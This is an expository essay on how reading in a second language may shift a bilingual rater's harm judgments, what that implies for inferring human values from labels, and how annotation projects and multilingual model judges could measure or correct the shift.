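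Suppose the rater in Manila sees the note to the neighbour twice, a month apart. The first time she reads everything in English and calls the note acceptable, because the man has lost a lot of sleep and is only being firm. The second time she reads an accurate Tagalog translation and calls the note unacceptable, because it threatens someone he has to live beside. She understood both versions. When a supervisor shows her the two answers, she stands by both.

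Both answers are about the same act, because the user will send the note in English either way and the Tagalog version exists only for her to read. A value learner (a system that infers what people value from their judgments) therefore has two conflicting answers to one question. If the note could be sent in Tagalog, both answers could be right, since the words might frighten a Tagalog-speaking neighbour more in that language.

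### The case for the English answer

Someone who favours the English answer could argue as follows:

1. Emotional reactions and accidents of wording often lead people astray.
2. These influences are weaker in a foreign language.
3. People using a foreign language still grasp everything that matters to the decision.
4. So when the two answers differ, the foreign-language one is more likely to be right.

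Keysar and colleagues' framing experiments support the first two steps. In *"Piensa" twice*, the paper on risk and money that Wickelmaier criticised, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2013) tested more than 700 people on a wider range of decisions. In one problem, students chose between a box with a known mix of colours and a box with an unknown mix, first to win on one colour and then to win on the other. Someone who avoids the unknown box because it may contain too little of the first colour should prefer it for the second. Only 4% of the students switched boxes this way in Spanish, compared with 12% in English, so they seem to have been more consistent in English, their foreign language.

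But a student who picks at random will switch half the time. If 18% of the English group had guessed and the rest had answered like the Spanish group, 12% would have switched, 71% would have chosen the known box twice and 17% the unknown box twice. The actual figures were 12%, 68% and 20%. The students rated their understanding at about 94%, which makes that much guessing less likely, but because guessing can produce greater consistency, the consistency is weak evidence of better judgment. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have right answers, students did no better in the foreign language, and the same was true in Milczarski and colleagues' pooled data.

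Fortune's *how to stomp out foolish business moves* (2014) advised chief executives to have their strategy teams discuss big decisions in a second language. In *Thinking in a Non-native Language*, McFarlane, Cipolletti Perez and Weissglass (2020) consider using a foreign language as a "nudge", which steers people's choices without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. They imagine a man named Vinny who is offered an investment with an even chance of returning 250% or nothing. He can afford to lose the money but declines because he fears the loss, and thinking it over in another language might help.

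McFarlane and colleagues also warn that the same technique can make decisions worse, citing evidence that people judge logical arguments less accurately in a second language. They are even more wary of using it on others, and consider transparency and prior consent essential. In one example, a lawyer insists on speaking English to a German client because she believes he will decide better that way. A company that has Tagalog speakers judge harm in English may already fall short of that standard by nudging its raters, probably without intending to and without telling them.

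The main weakness of the argument is that it generalises from problems where the mistake is easy to identify. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so anyone whose choice depends on the wording has made a mistake. There is no such test for the note. Calling the milder answer less biased assumes that the fear the note provokes is irrelevant. Emotions are sometimes misplaced, as when people feel disgust at clean recycled water, but the fear a threat causes is a large part of what makes threatening someone wrong. Even *Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices*, which Keysar and Albert Costa co-wrote with Hayakawa and others, says that whether a foreign language improves decisions "entirely depends on the type of problem".

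A defender could make the narrower claim that we should trust the second language wherever it weakens an influence that nobody would defend. If the rater's Tagalog scores changed with the sender's surname and her English scores didn't, English would be the better guide on that point. This is convincing, but it gives no reason to prefer her English answer about the note itself.

### The case for the Tagalog answer

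The opposite argument starts from the premise that feelings and remembered rules are often evidence that an act is wrong. If both are harder to reach in a second language, and nothing replaces them, the native-language judgment is better informed. Geipel and colleagues' explanation, that people have poorer access to norms in a foreign language, would support the claim that this evidence is harder to reach.

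Dias Costa (2026) argues in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* that using a second language takes effort, and that some reasons are harder to put into words than others. Saying that five people will live instead of one takes little more than arithmetic, but explaining why nobody may use one person's death to save the others takes a much richer moral vocabulary. People under strain therefore fall back on counting outcomes and give thinner justifications. On this account, the utilitarian shift is a loss, even though it looks like better reasoning. This fits the finding that people using a second language can become less sensitive to both rules and consequences.

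Dias Costa illustrates this with a hospital ethics committee discussing in English whether to withdraw a patient's treatment. The patient's mother speaks through an interpreter. The committee increasingly discusses bed-days and probabilities, which translate quickly, while her account of duty and promise reaches them late and in fragments. When a bilingual clinician restates the mother's reasons in her own language before translating them, the committee reopens a question it had thought settled.

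The paper is theoretical and has no new data, but it makes testable predictions. People who find the second language harder should give thinner reasons even when they make the same choice, and the difference should shrink as their reading improves. Other kinds of mental load should have the same effect in people's native language. However, a short explanation in English may only show that writing English is hard. To separate writing difficulty from thinner reasoning, researchers could have people judge a case in English and explain their answer in Tagalog, and vice versa. The theory also predicts little loss for raters who read English easily. Most raters click a button without giving any reasons.

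A better argument for the Tagalog answer concerns the neighbour. If he grew up speaking English, he will read the note in the language in which threats probably affect him most. The rater's reaction in Tagalog may then resemble his more closely than her reaction in English does. (If he also learned English at school, her English reaction could be the better guide.)

But native-language reactions also include prejudices. The students Geipel and colleagues tested were more lenient in a foreign language towards a man who ate his dead dog and towards siblings who had consensual sex. Whether their foreign-language judgments were worse depends on whether those harmless acts are wrong. A rater whose family taught her to despise gay couples might score an innocent love story about one as more offensive in her native language. Defenders of native-language judgment can reply that emotions can be useful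 without being infallible, and that someone who notices more can still correct a prejudice by thinking about it. That seems right, but it is a reason to consult both answers rather than to follow the Tagalog one. The argument also favours whichever language a rater associates with the relevant norms, and for some raters in Manila that may be English.

The evidence is mixed on whether people behave worse in a foreign language. One might expect them to if they had less moral information in that language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments in which people rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting higher numbers. Some groups cheated less in a foreign language, while Chinese and German speakers showed no consistent difference. Follow-up work suggests that using a foreign language increases cheating when people see cheating as shameful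 and reduces it when they see it as clever.

### The case for neither

Perhaps the rater had no settled view of the note until someone asked her. If so, she may have done what people often do, which is to form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Language affects what comes to mind, as do many other things. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, people changed more than a quarter of their hate-speech labels even when they reread the same comments in the same language. So different answers in two languages needn't mean that one language distorts a fixed opinion.

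There may still be something to measure even if a rater gives different answers in her two languages. A bathroom scale may read differently on tiles and on carpet, but the person standing on it still has a weight. The rater would presumably condemn "I will burn your house down" in both languages, so she can't be inventing every judgment on the spot. Someone who favours neither answer can reply that we can check a scale against a known weight but have no known value to check a moral judgment against.

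The reply is strongest for borderline cases, where a modest shift changes the label. In these cases, a value learner would do better to record that the rater is divided than to treat one of her answers as an error. A model with this information could offer the user the polite complaint, assuming the rater accepts it in both languages.

### Would reflection settle it?

Showing her both answers and asking her to think again would sometimes resolve the conflict. She might realise that she had never pictured the neighbour opening the note when she answered in English, or that the Tagalog words had reminded her of an uncle she was afraid of. Either discovery would give her a reason of her own to withdraw one answer.

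But she has to reflect in some language. If Dias Costa is right, a discussion in English will favour the reasons that are easiest to state in English. The person leading the discussion can also influence her judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing arguments for one of the answers. Knowing about the foreign-language effect might also change it, and McFarlane and colleagues point out that most of the research ignores this possibility.

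It would be fairer to have raters reflect in both languages, with half of them starting in each. If they reached the same conclusion whichever language they started in, it would more plausibly be their considered view than either first answer. Nobody seems to have tried this with raters. This method also wouldn't help with the rater in the thought experiment, who has considered both answers and still holds both.

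### One pair of answers, several explanations

Suppose she scores the note's severity as 4 in English and 6 in Tagalog, and that scores of 5 and above count as unacceptable. Suppose also that each score is her real view plus a bias that comes with the language. At least three explanations then fit:

| Explanation | Her real view | Bias in English | Bias in Tagalog | Score in English | Score in Tagalog |
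| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English dulls the threat | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Tagalog exaggerates the threat | 4 | 0 | +2 | 4 | 6 |
| Each language distorts a little | 5 | −1 | +1 | 4 | 6 |

The two explanations predict the same scores but imply different things about what she values. If the threat seems too mild to her in English, a model that follows her values shouldn't write the note, but if it seems too serious to her in Tagalog, the model may. Researchers call this an identification problem because no one can tell from the data which explanation is true.

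Collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't help. If she scores ten notes in both languages, we have 20 scores and 12 unknowns (ten real views and two biases). We still can't solve for the unknowns, because adding 1 to all ten real views and subtracting 1 from both biases leaves every predicted score the same. Even if we record the language of each score, we can learn only that the two biases differ by 2 points, not which language is responsible.

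Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two. Applied to the rater, even these explanations fit every label she has ever given:

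- She wants to give exactly the labels she gives, and always succeeds.
- She doesn't care about the labels at all and would give the same ones whatever she wanted.
- She wants the opposite of every label she gives, and always fails.

Preferring simpler explanations would not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and by that measure the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Simplicity is also no help in choosing between a sensible explanation and its mirror image, because reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra instructions.

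They give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think Bob probably has weaker cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

People don't take such explanations seriously in everyday life because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can learn them from behaviour alone. They rule out the possibility that a rater wants the opposite of everything she says, but people who share them can still disagree about the three rows of the table. Following the Tagalog answer means assuming the first row, and following the English answer means assuming the second. A developer who trains on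 English ratings without correcting them has in effect assumed the second row, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

### When the assumption is wrong

Even a small mistake in the assumption a developer picks could do a lot of damage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different kinds of irrationality and tried to infer their goals. Assuming the wrong kind harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she sees both will infer that the small one is worth nearly as much to her.

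Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result. It is possible to construct tiny departures from the assumed behaviour that cause huge errors in the inferred reward. These constructions are contrived, however. Under a smoothness condition that many natural biases seem to meet, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most

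(2 / *c*) × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the real behaviour is from the assumed behaviour, and *c* measures how sharply the behaviour pins down the reward.

Suppose the rater's scores are normally distributed around their average with standard deviation σ, and the developer overlooks a bias of *b* points. Then *c* is 1/σ² and KL is *b*²/(2σ²), so the limit is *b*². Overlooking a 2-point bias therefore leads to an error of only 2 points, as in the table. The error is proportional to the bias, though 2 points are enough to change the label of a borderline note. The result doesn't remove the identification problem, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model of the person would determine a single reward.

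Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They find that in all three standard models of how wants lead to behaviour, even a slight mistake about how much a person discounts the future can produce a large error in the inferred reward. But their results concern sequences of decisions, and a single rating involves no discounting, so the proportional result is probably the better guide for raters.

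### Her own values or a written policy

An observer who knows the right answers is in a much better position. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses users who repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs, like gamblers in front of several slot machines. Suppose a gambler always mistakes a third of her losses for wins. A machine that pays out 40% of the time then seems to pay out 60% of the time, and she chooses exactly as an unbiased gambler would if it really did. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess whether such a person is biased. In their simulations, an observer who also saw the payouts could tell whether the person was biased.

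They also show that an observer can expose confirmation bias by staging a series of losses, because someone who is sure of a machine will explain the losses away and keep playing. The test can fail when the bias is fixed, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the person already believes. The shift in judgment from using a second language seems closer to a fixed bias.

Some rating tasks have an equivalent of the payouts. Suppose a company's written policy is to label a message harmful if it warns of consequences unless the recipient complies. The note does this, so the correct label is "harmful", and the rater's English answer is wrong even if she sincerely believes it. If the people who wrote the policy would score the note's severity as 6, her bias on this task is −2 in English and 0 in Tagalog. The developer can conclude that she applies this policy better in Tagalog without needing a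 theory of moral emotion. With another policy or another rater, the same comparison might favour English.

The policy still rests on normative assumptions, which its writers made when they decided what to prohibit. Most policies also contain words such as "abusive" or "unreasonable" that leave part of the judgment to the reader. Somebody has to write the reference answers for those parts, and the language that person reads in may affect their judgment too.

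In other tasks, such as Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, raters report their own values. These tasks have no correct answers to check against, and the developer has to choose between the three positions. Many real tasks combine a policy with the rater's own preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT guidelines, for example, ruled out threats but left borderline cases to the raters' preferences. The same rating can then be wrong under the policy and still accurately reflect what the rater prefers.

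Premise 6 is therefore easiest to defend for policy tasks, where it holds if the shift moves labels away from the reference answers. A developer can check whether it does. The premise has no general defence for tasks about people's own values, because it isn't clear that the rater's English answers represent her values any worse than her Tagalog ones. But her English answers are incomplete, because they don't show that she would object to the same note in Tagalog.

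## What annotation projects can do

A project that suspects its raters judge harm differently in English can respond in several ways. Some cost almost nothing, while others would put second-language raters, such as those in Manila, out of work. Nobody seems to have tested any of them as a remedy for the foreign-language effect, so the evidence for each is indirect.

### Recording languages and spreading the work

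The cheapest step is to improve the registration form. Projects can ask raters which languages they grew up with, where they learned English and how often they use it outside work, and can replace self-rated skill with a short reading test. Frequency of use matters even where English has no official status. In Cyprus, people use it widely in education and tourism, and Nebrija University's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement* suggests that such intense daily exposure affects moral decisions. The form should also accept more than one native language. *ToxiREX* lists two annotators with two native languages each, one from Mexico (English and Spanish) and one from Turkey (English and Turkish).

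Recording raters' languages makes other remedies possible, though it doesn't correct any labels itself. For example, a project can give each topic a similar mix of raters, so that a reward model doesn't learn one standard for harassment and another for medical advice. Any shift in the ratings would remain, but it would be consistent across topics. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a person's first language can reveal their ethnic group, as it often does in Kenya.

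### Rating in the native language

If reading English causes the shift, the rater in Manila could read Tagalog instead. The project would first have to translate a model's English replies, and translation can also shift labels.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured how much the language of a reply changes an AI rater's harm score. The researchers had GPT-4o score AI replies in Igbo and Swahili for harm from 1 to 5, counting 3 and above as harmful. They then machine-translated the replies into English and had GPT-4o score them again, with everything else unchanged. For each language, they used one sample of replies to translated requests and another of replies from models they had told which language to answer in.

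| Replies | Number | Harmful in the original | Harmful in English | Safe became harmful | Harmful became safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Igbo, translated requests | 163 | 46.6% | 57.1% | 31 | 14 |
| Igbo, required language | 169 | 47.9% | 57.4% | 20 | 4 |
| Swahili, translated requests | 148 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 18 | 7 |
| Swahili, required language | 171 | 49.7% | 49.1% | 8 | 9 |

In three of the four samples, the share labeled harmful rose by 7 to 10 points, about the size of the shift a project would be trying to remove. In the fourth, the total hardly moved even though 17 individual labels changed.

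The translator may have turned clumsy replies into clearer instructions, which would make translation the source of the error. Or GPT-4o may have missed harm in Igbo that it detected in English, in which case the English labels are better. No native speaker of Igbo or Swahili checked the labels, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. The choice of translator also mattered. When the researchers used a second translation service on some of the replies to translated requests, all three labels agreed for only 60% of the Igbo replies and 76% of the Swahili ones.

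A project in Manila would translate in the other direction, for human readers, so these figures don't predict whether Tagalog versions would seem harsher or milder. They do show that a project can't assume a translation will seem as harmful as the original. A stock threat such as "you will regret it" could easily become a plain prediction in another language.

Having people check translations is slow. For the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, experts translated or checked test questions in ten languages. This is feasible for a fixed test set but would be very expensive for millions of new comparisons. Native-language rating makes most sense for text originally written in the rater's language and for a small sample used to check a project's English labels.

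### Showing both versions

A rater could also score the English note, then read it in Tagalog and score it again. She might notice that the translation had lost the threat, or that she had missed it in English. Comparing the scores would show which texts she has conflicting judgments about, which matters most when the project is meant to measure her own values.

A rater's second score would probably stay close to her first, because people like to be consistent, so the gap between them would understate the effect of language. Reading everything twice would also roughly double the rating time. Showing the translation only for borderline texts would take less time. If one text in ten falls within half a point of the cut-off, the extra reading is about 10%. The project would have to recheck texts on both sides of the cut-off, because if it rechecked only those labelled safe, random changes of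 mind could only add harmful labels.

### Definitions and anchored scales

An anchored scale describes what each score means. On the scale that GPT-4o used for the Igbo and Swahili replies, a 3 means that the model engaged with a harmful request without taking precautions, and a 4 means that the reply contains prohibited content but doesn't fully do what the user asked. When the cut-off for "harmful" was 4 instead of 3, labels for the original and the translation agreed 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 72% to 90%. Part of the increase may arise because fewer replies count as harmful at the higher cut-off, and two sets of labels agree more often by chance when one label is rare.

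Answers to questions about something visible in the text also seem to depend less on language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports how six models judged the same replies in English and in five translations. For replies about matters such as regulated advice, each judge was fairly consistent across languages about whether the reply explained its decision (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.97). The five judges with a usable figure were less consistent about whether the reply was safe (0.09 to 0.58). People may not behave like these models, but Davani and colleagues similarly found that a written definition narrowed the differences between regions without removing them.

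Giving raters a detailed definition of harm is probably the most cost-effective remedy for tasks that apply a written policy, since it also reduces disagreements that have nothing to do with language. It suits tasks about raters' own values less well, because a rater who follows the definition reports what it implies rather than what she thinks.

### A statistical correction

Exam boards have long dealt with examiners who mark more strictly than others. Many use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the strictness of the examiner together. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to hate-speech ratings, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and model raters. A project could add a term for the language of the task:

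log [P(score *k* + 1) / P(score *k*)] = θ − ρ − τ − λ × L2

Here θ is how harmful the text is, ρ is how much harm this rater needs to see before she gives a higher score, and τ is how hard it is in general to move from score *k* to the next one. L2 is 1 if she is working in her second language and 0 if not, so λ measures how much milder the text seems in that language. Suppose she is equally likely to give a note a 2 or a 3 in Tagalog, so the left side is 0. If λ is 0.3, the odds of a 3 over a 2 fall to 0.74 in English, and she chooses the 3 over the 2 43% of the time. Once λ is known, the project can add the 0.3 back.

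The correction takes little computation, but it requires at least some raters to work in both languages. If every Tagalog speaker works only in English, λ can't be estimated separately from their personal strictness, because raising λ by 0.3 and lowering each of their ρ values by 0.3 gives identical predictions. When raters do work in both languages, λ will also include the effect of any translation errors.

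A single λ can also hide the problem, because if English makes threats seem milder and insults seem worse, the two shifts could cancel out. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) makes the related point that such models usually treat a rater's severity as constant across everything she rates, which may be unrealistic. A separate λ for each kind of text would help, though each would need enough bilingual ratings of its own. The formula also can't show whether the project should correct towards the Tagalog or the English score.

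### Excluding non-native raters

The most drastic option is to hire only native speakers, and some research projects come close. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) accepted only annotators with native or near-native proficiency. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), English was the primary language of 99.75% of the annotators, or all but one of about 400.

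Requiring raters to be native English speakers would remove any shift caused by reading English as a second language, along with mistakes from limited English. But it would also exclude people who know things that native speakers often don't. A rater from Ohio may see no harm in a slur against Filipinos or in giving a clock, which Pluralis's bilingual raters would recognise as taboo. A strict language requirement can also limit a team to a few countries, as in the 2024 project, whose six annotators all lived in France, Britain or the United States.

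Excluding second-language raters also takes paid work away from people because of a shift in judgment that nobody has measured in them. A native-language requirement would exclude many skilled English speakers, such as a Kenyan lawyer who has argued in English for twenty years, but admit a teenager in Ohio who reads carelessly. If the concern is comprehension, a reading test that includes implied threats and sarcasm would measure it more directly and give everyone the same chance.

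### Do model judges avoid the problem?

A model judge can pick up the foreign-language effect from the human labels it has to match, even though it has no native language. Its verdicts also depend on language for other reasons.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges across several languages or in languages that are rare in training data. One paper found that verdicts agreed across 25 languages with a kappa of only about 0.3 (kappa works much like alpha). Eight never compared the judge with people or any other reference. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes joint government tests in which model judges differed materially from human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Skill in a language doesn't guarantee good judgment in it. In *Safety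 is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model that ranked best on a Korean general knowledge test ranked worst as a judge of safety in Korean.

Projects therefore need to check a judge in each language. This can be affordable. For *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual people audited 5% of GPT-4o's labels across 12 South Asian languages and agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of about 0.64). But the result of a check may not hold for the next version of the model. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) found that successive versions of ChatGPT made the same moral choice 82.4% of the time, and successive versions of Claude Sonnet 70.6%.

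Most of these judges are older models, and newer ones may be steadier. Model judges also have the advantage that a developer can rerun one in another language within minutes and see how many labels change.

### Models that judge differently in different languages

Models' own moral judgments also change with the language, and the change can look like the foreign-language effect. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese collection. On average, the models condemned people less often in Chinese than in English. For nine models, the researchers separately varied the language of the story and the language of the written reasoning. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of condemnations by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 3.5 for changing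 the story's language. The models' moral priorities stayed much the same, so the language mostly affected how harshly they judged.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional country on whether to launch a nuclear strike that would win the game at no risk. Language had no effect on five of them, but most of those five recommended launching almost every time, which left little room for an effect. Language shifted the other four in different directions. Each figure below is the share of 30 runs in which the model recommended launching.

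| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, evenly matched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The results don't support treating English as a model's native language and the others as foreign ones. If that were right, all three foreign languages should have shifted Gemini in the same direction, and they didn't. Claude Sonnet should also have been less moralistic in Japanese, but when it was already winning, it used moral vocabulary in 80% of its Japanese answers, compared with 43% of its English ones.

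Explanations for the effect in humans involve learning one language in childhood and another in a classroom, and the strain of reading. A model learns all its languages from text, but who wrote the text and what they wrote about vary by language. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of their victims. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposes that a language reflects its speakers' experience of courts and officials. In that study of nine languages, models' ratings diverged more for ambiguous stories about institutions than for private conflicts, but the main planned comparison, between ambiguous and explicit stories, narrowly missed statistical significance. Another possible explanation is that models reason less in some languages. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese reasoning was about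 a quarter as long as the English.

Models also do not reliably take on the values of the people who speak a language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models' judgments differed across six languages, though their reasoning stayed broadly similar, and that there was little match with the values of the human communities. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's answers varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. Asking a model to judge the note in Tagalog is therefore a poor substitute for asking the rater in Manila.

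### The experiment that would answer the question

Abercrombie and colleagues measured whether annotators agreed with themselves across languages, which can't show the direction of a shift. A better experiment would use working raters, such as Tagalog speakers in Manila who already label English text. Each rater would label some messages in English and others in Tagalog, assigned at random, and would never see the same message twice. They would follow the company's real guidelines, written in the language of the message. This design would hold culture constant by comparing each rater's judgments in one language with the same rater's judgments in the other.

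Half the messages should be written first in English and half in Tagalog, so that the Tagalog version isn't always the translation. The researchers should also recruit Filipinos who grew up speaking English at home and read Tagalog well. If the Tagalog wording is harsher, it should seem harsher to them too, but an effect of reading in a second language should not appear in the same form.

Before collecting data, the researchers would register the direction they expect. Earlier studies suggest that, in English, veiled threats should receive fewer "harmful" labels and insults should receive more, so each kind of message needs its own test.

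Suppose the true shares are 20% in one language and 25% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent labels needed in each language is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

However, labels from the same person aren't independent. If each rater labelled 50 messages in only one language, and differences between raters accounted for a tenth of the variation, the design effect would be 5.9. The experiment would then need about 6,400 labels from 129 people in each language.

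Having every rater work in both languages is more efficient than giving each rater only one, because a strict rater is strict in both and that strictness cancels out when the languages are compared. Raters and messages may still differ in how much language affects them. The table assumes 80 raters and 400 messages of one kind, with each rater labelling 50 messages in each language. The assumed sizes are guesses that a pilot study should replace.

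| Source of uncertainty | Assumed size | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance in individual labels | 8 points per rater | 0.9 points |
| Raters differ in their shift | 10 points per rater | 1.1 points |
| Messages differ in their shift | 20 points per message | 1.0 point |
| All three together | | 1.7 points |

Detecting a 5-point shift requires a total standard error of at most about 1.8 points (5 / 2.8), so this is just precise enough. With only 100 messages, the last source of error alone would contribute 2 points, and adding raters could not make up for it. Comparing the two groups of Filipinos would take about 100 raters in each, if quirks of translation affect both groups alike.

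Testing threats and insults separately would require translating 800 messages and collecting 200 labels from each rater, which would take each rater a little over three hours at a minute per label. Any large AI company could afford that. If the estimated shift for threats were zero, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.4 points either way, which would rule out a 5-point shift for these raters.
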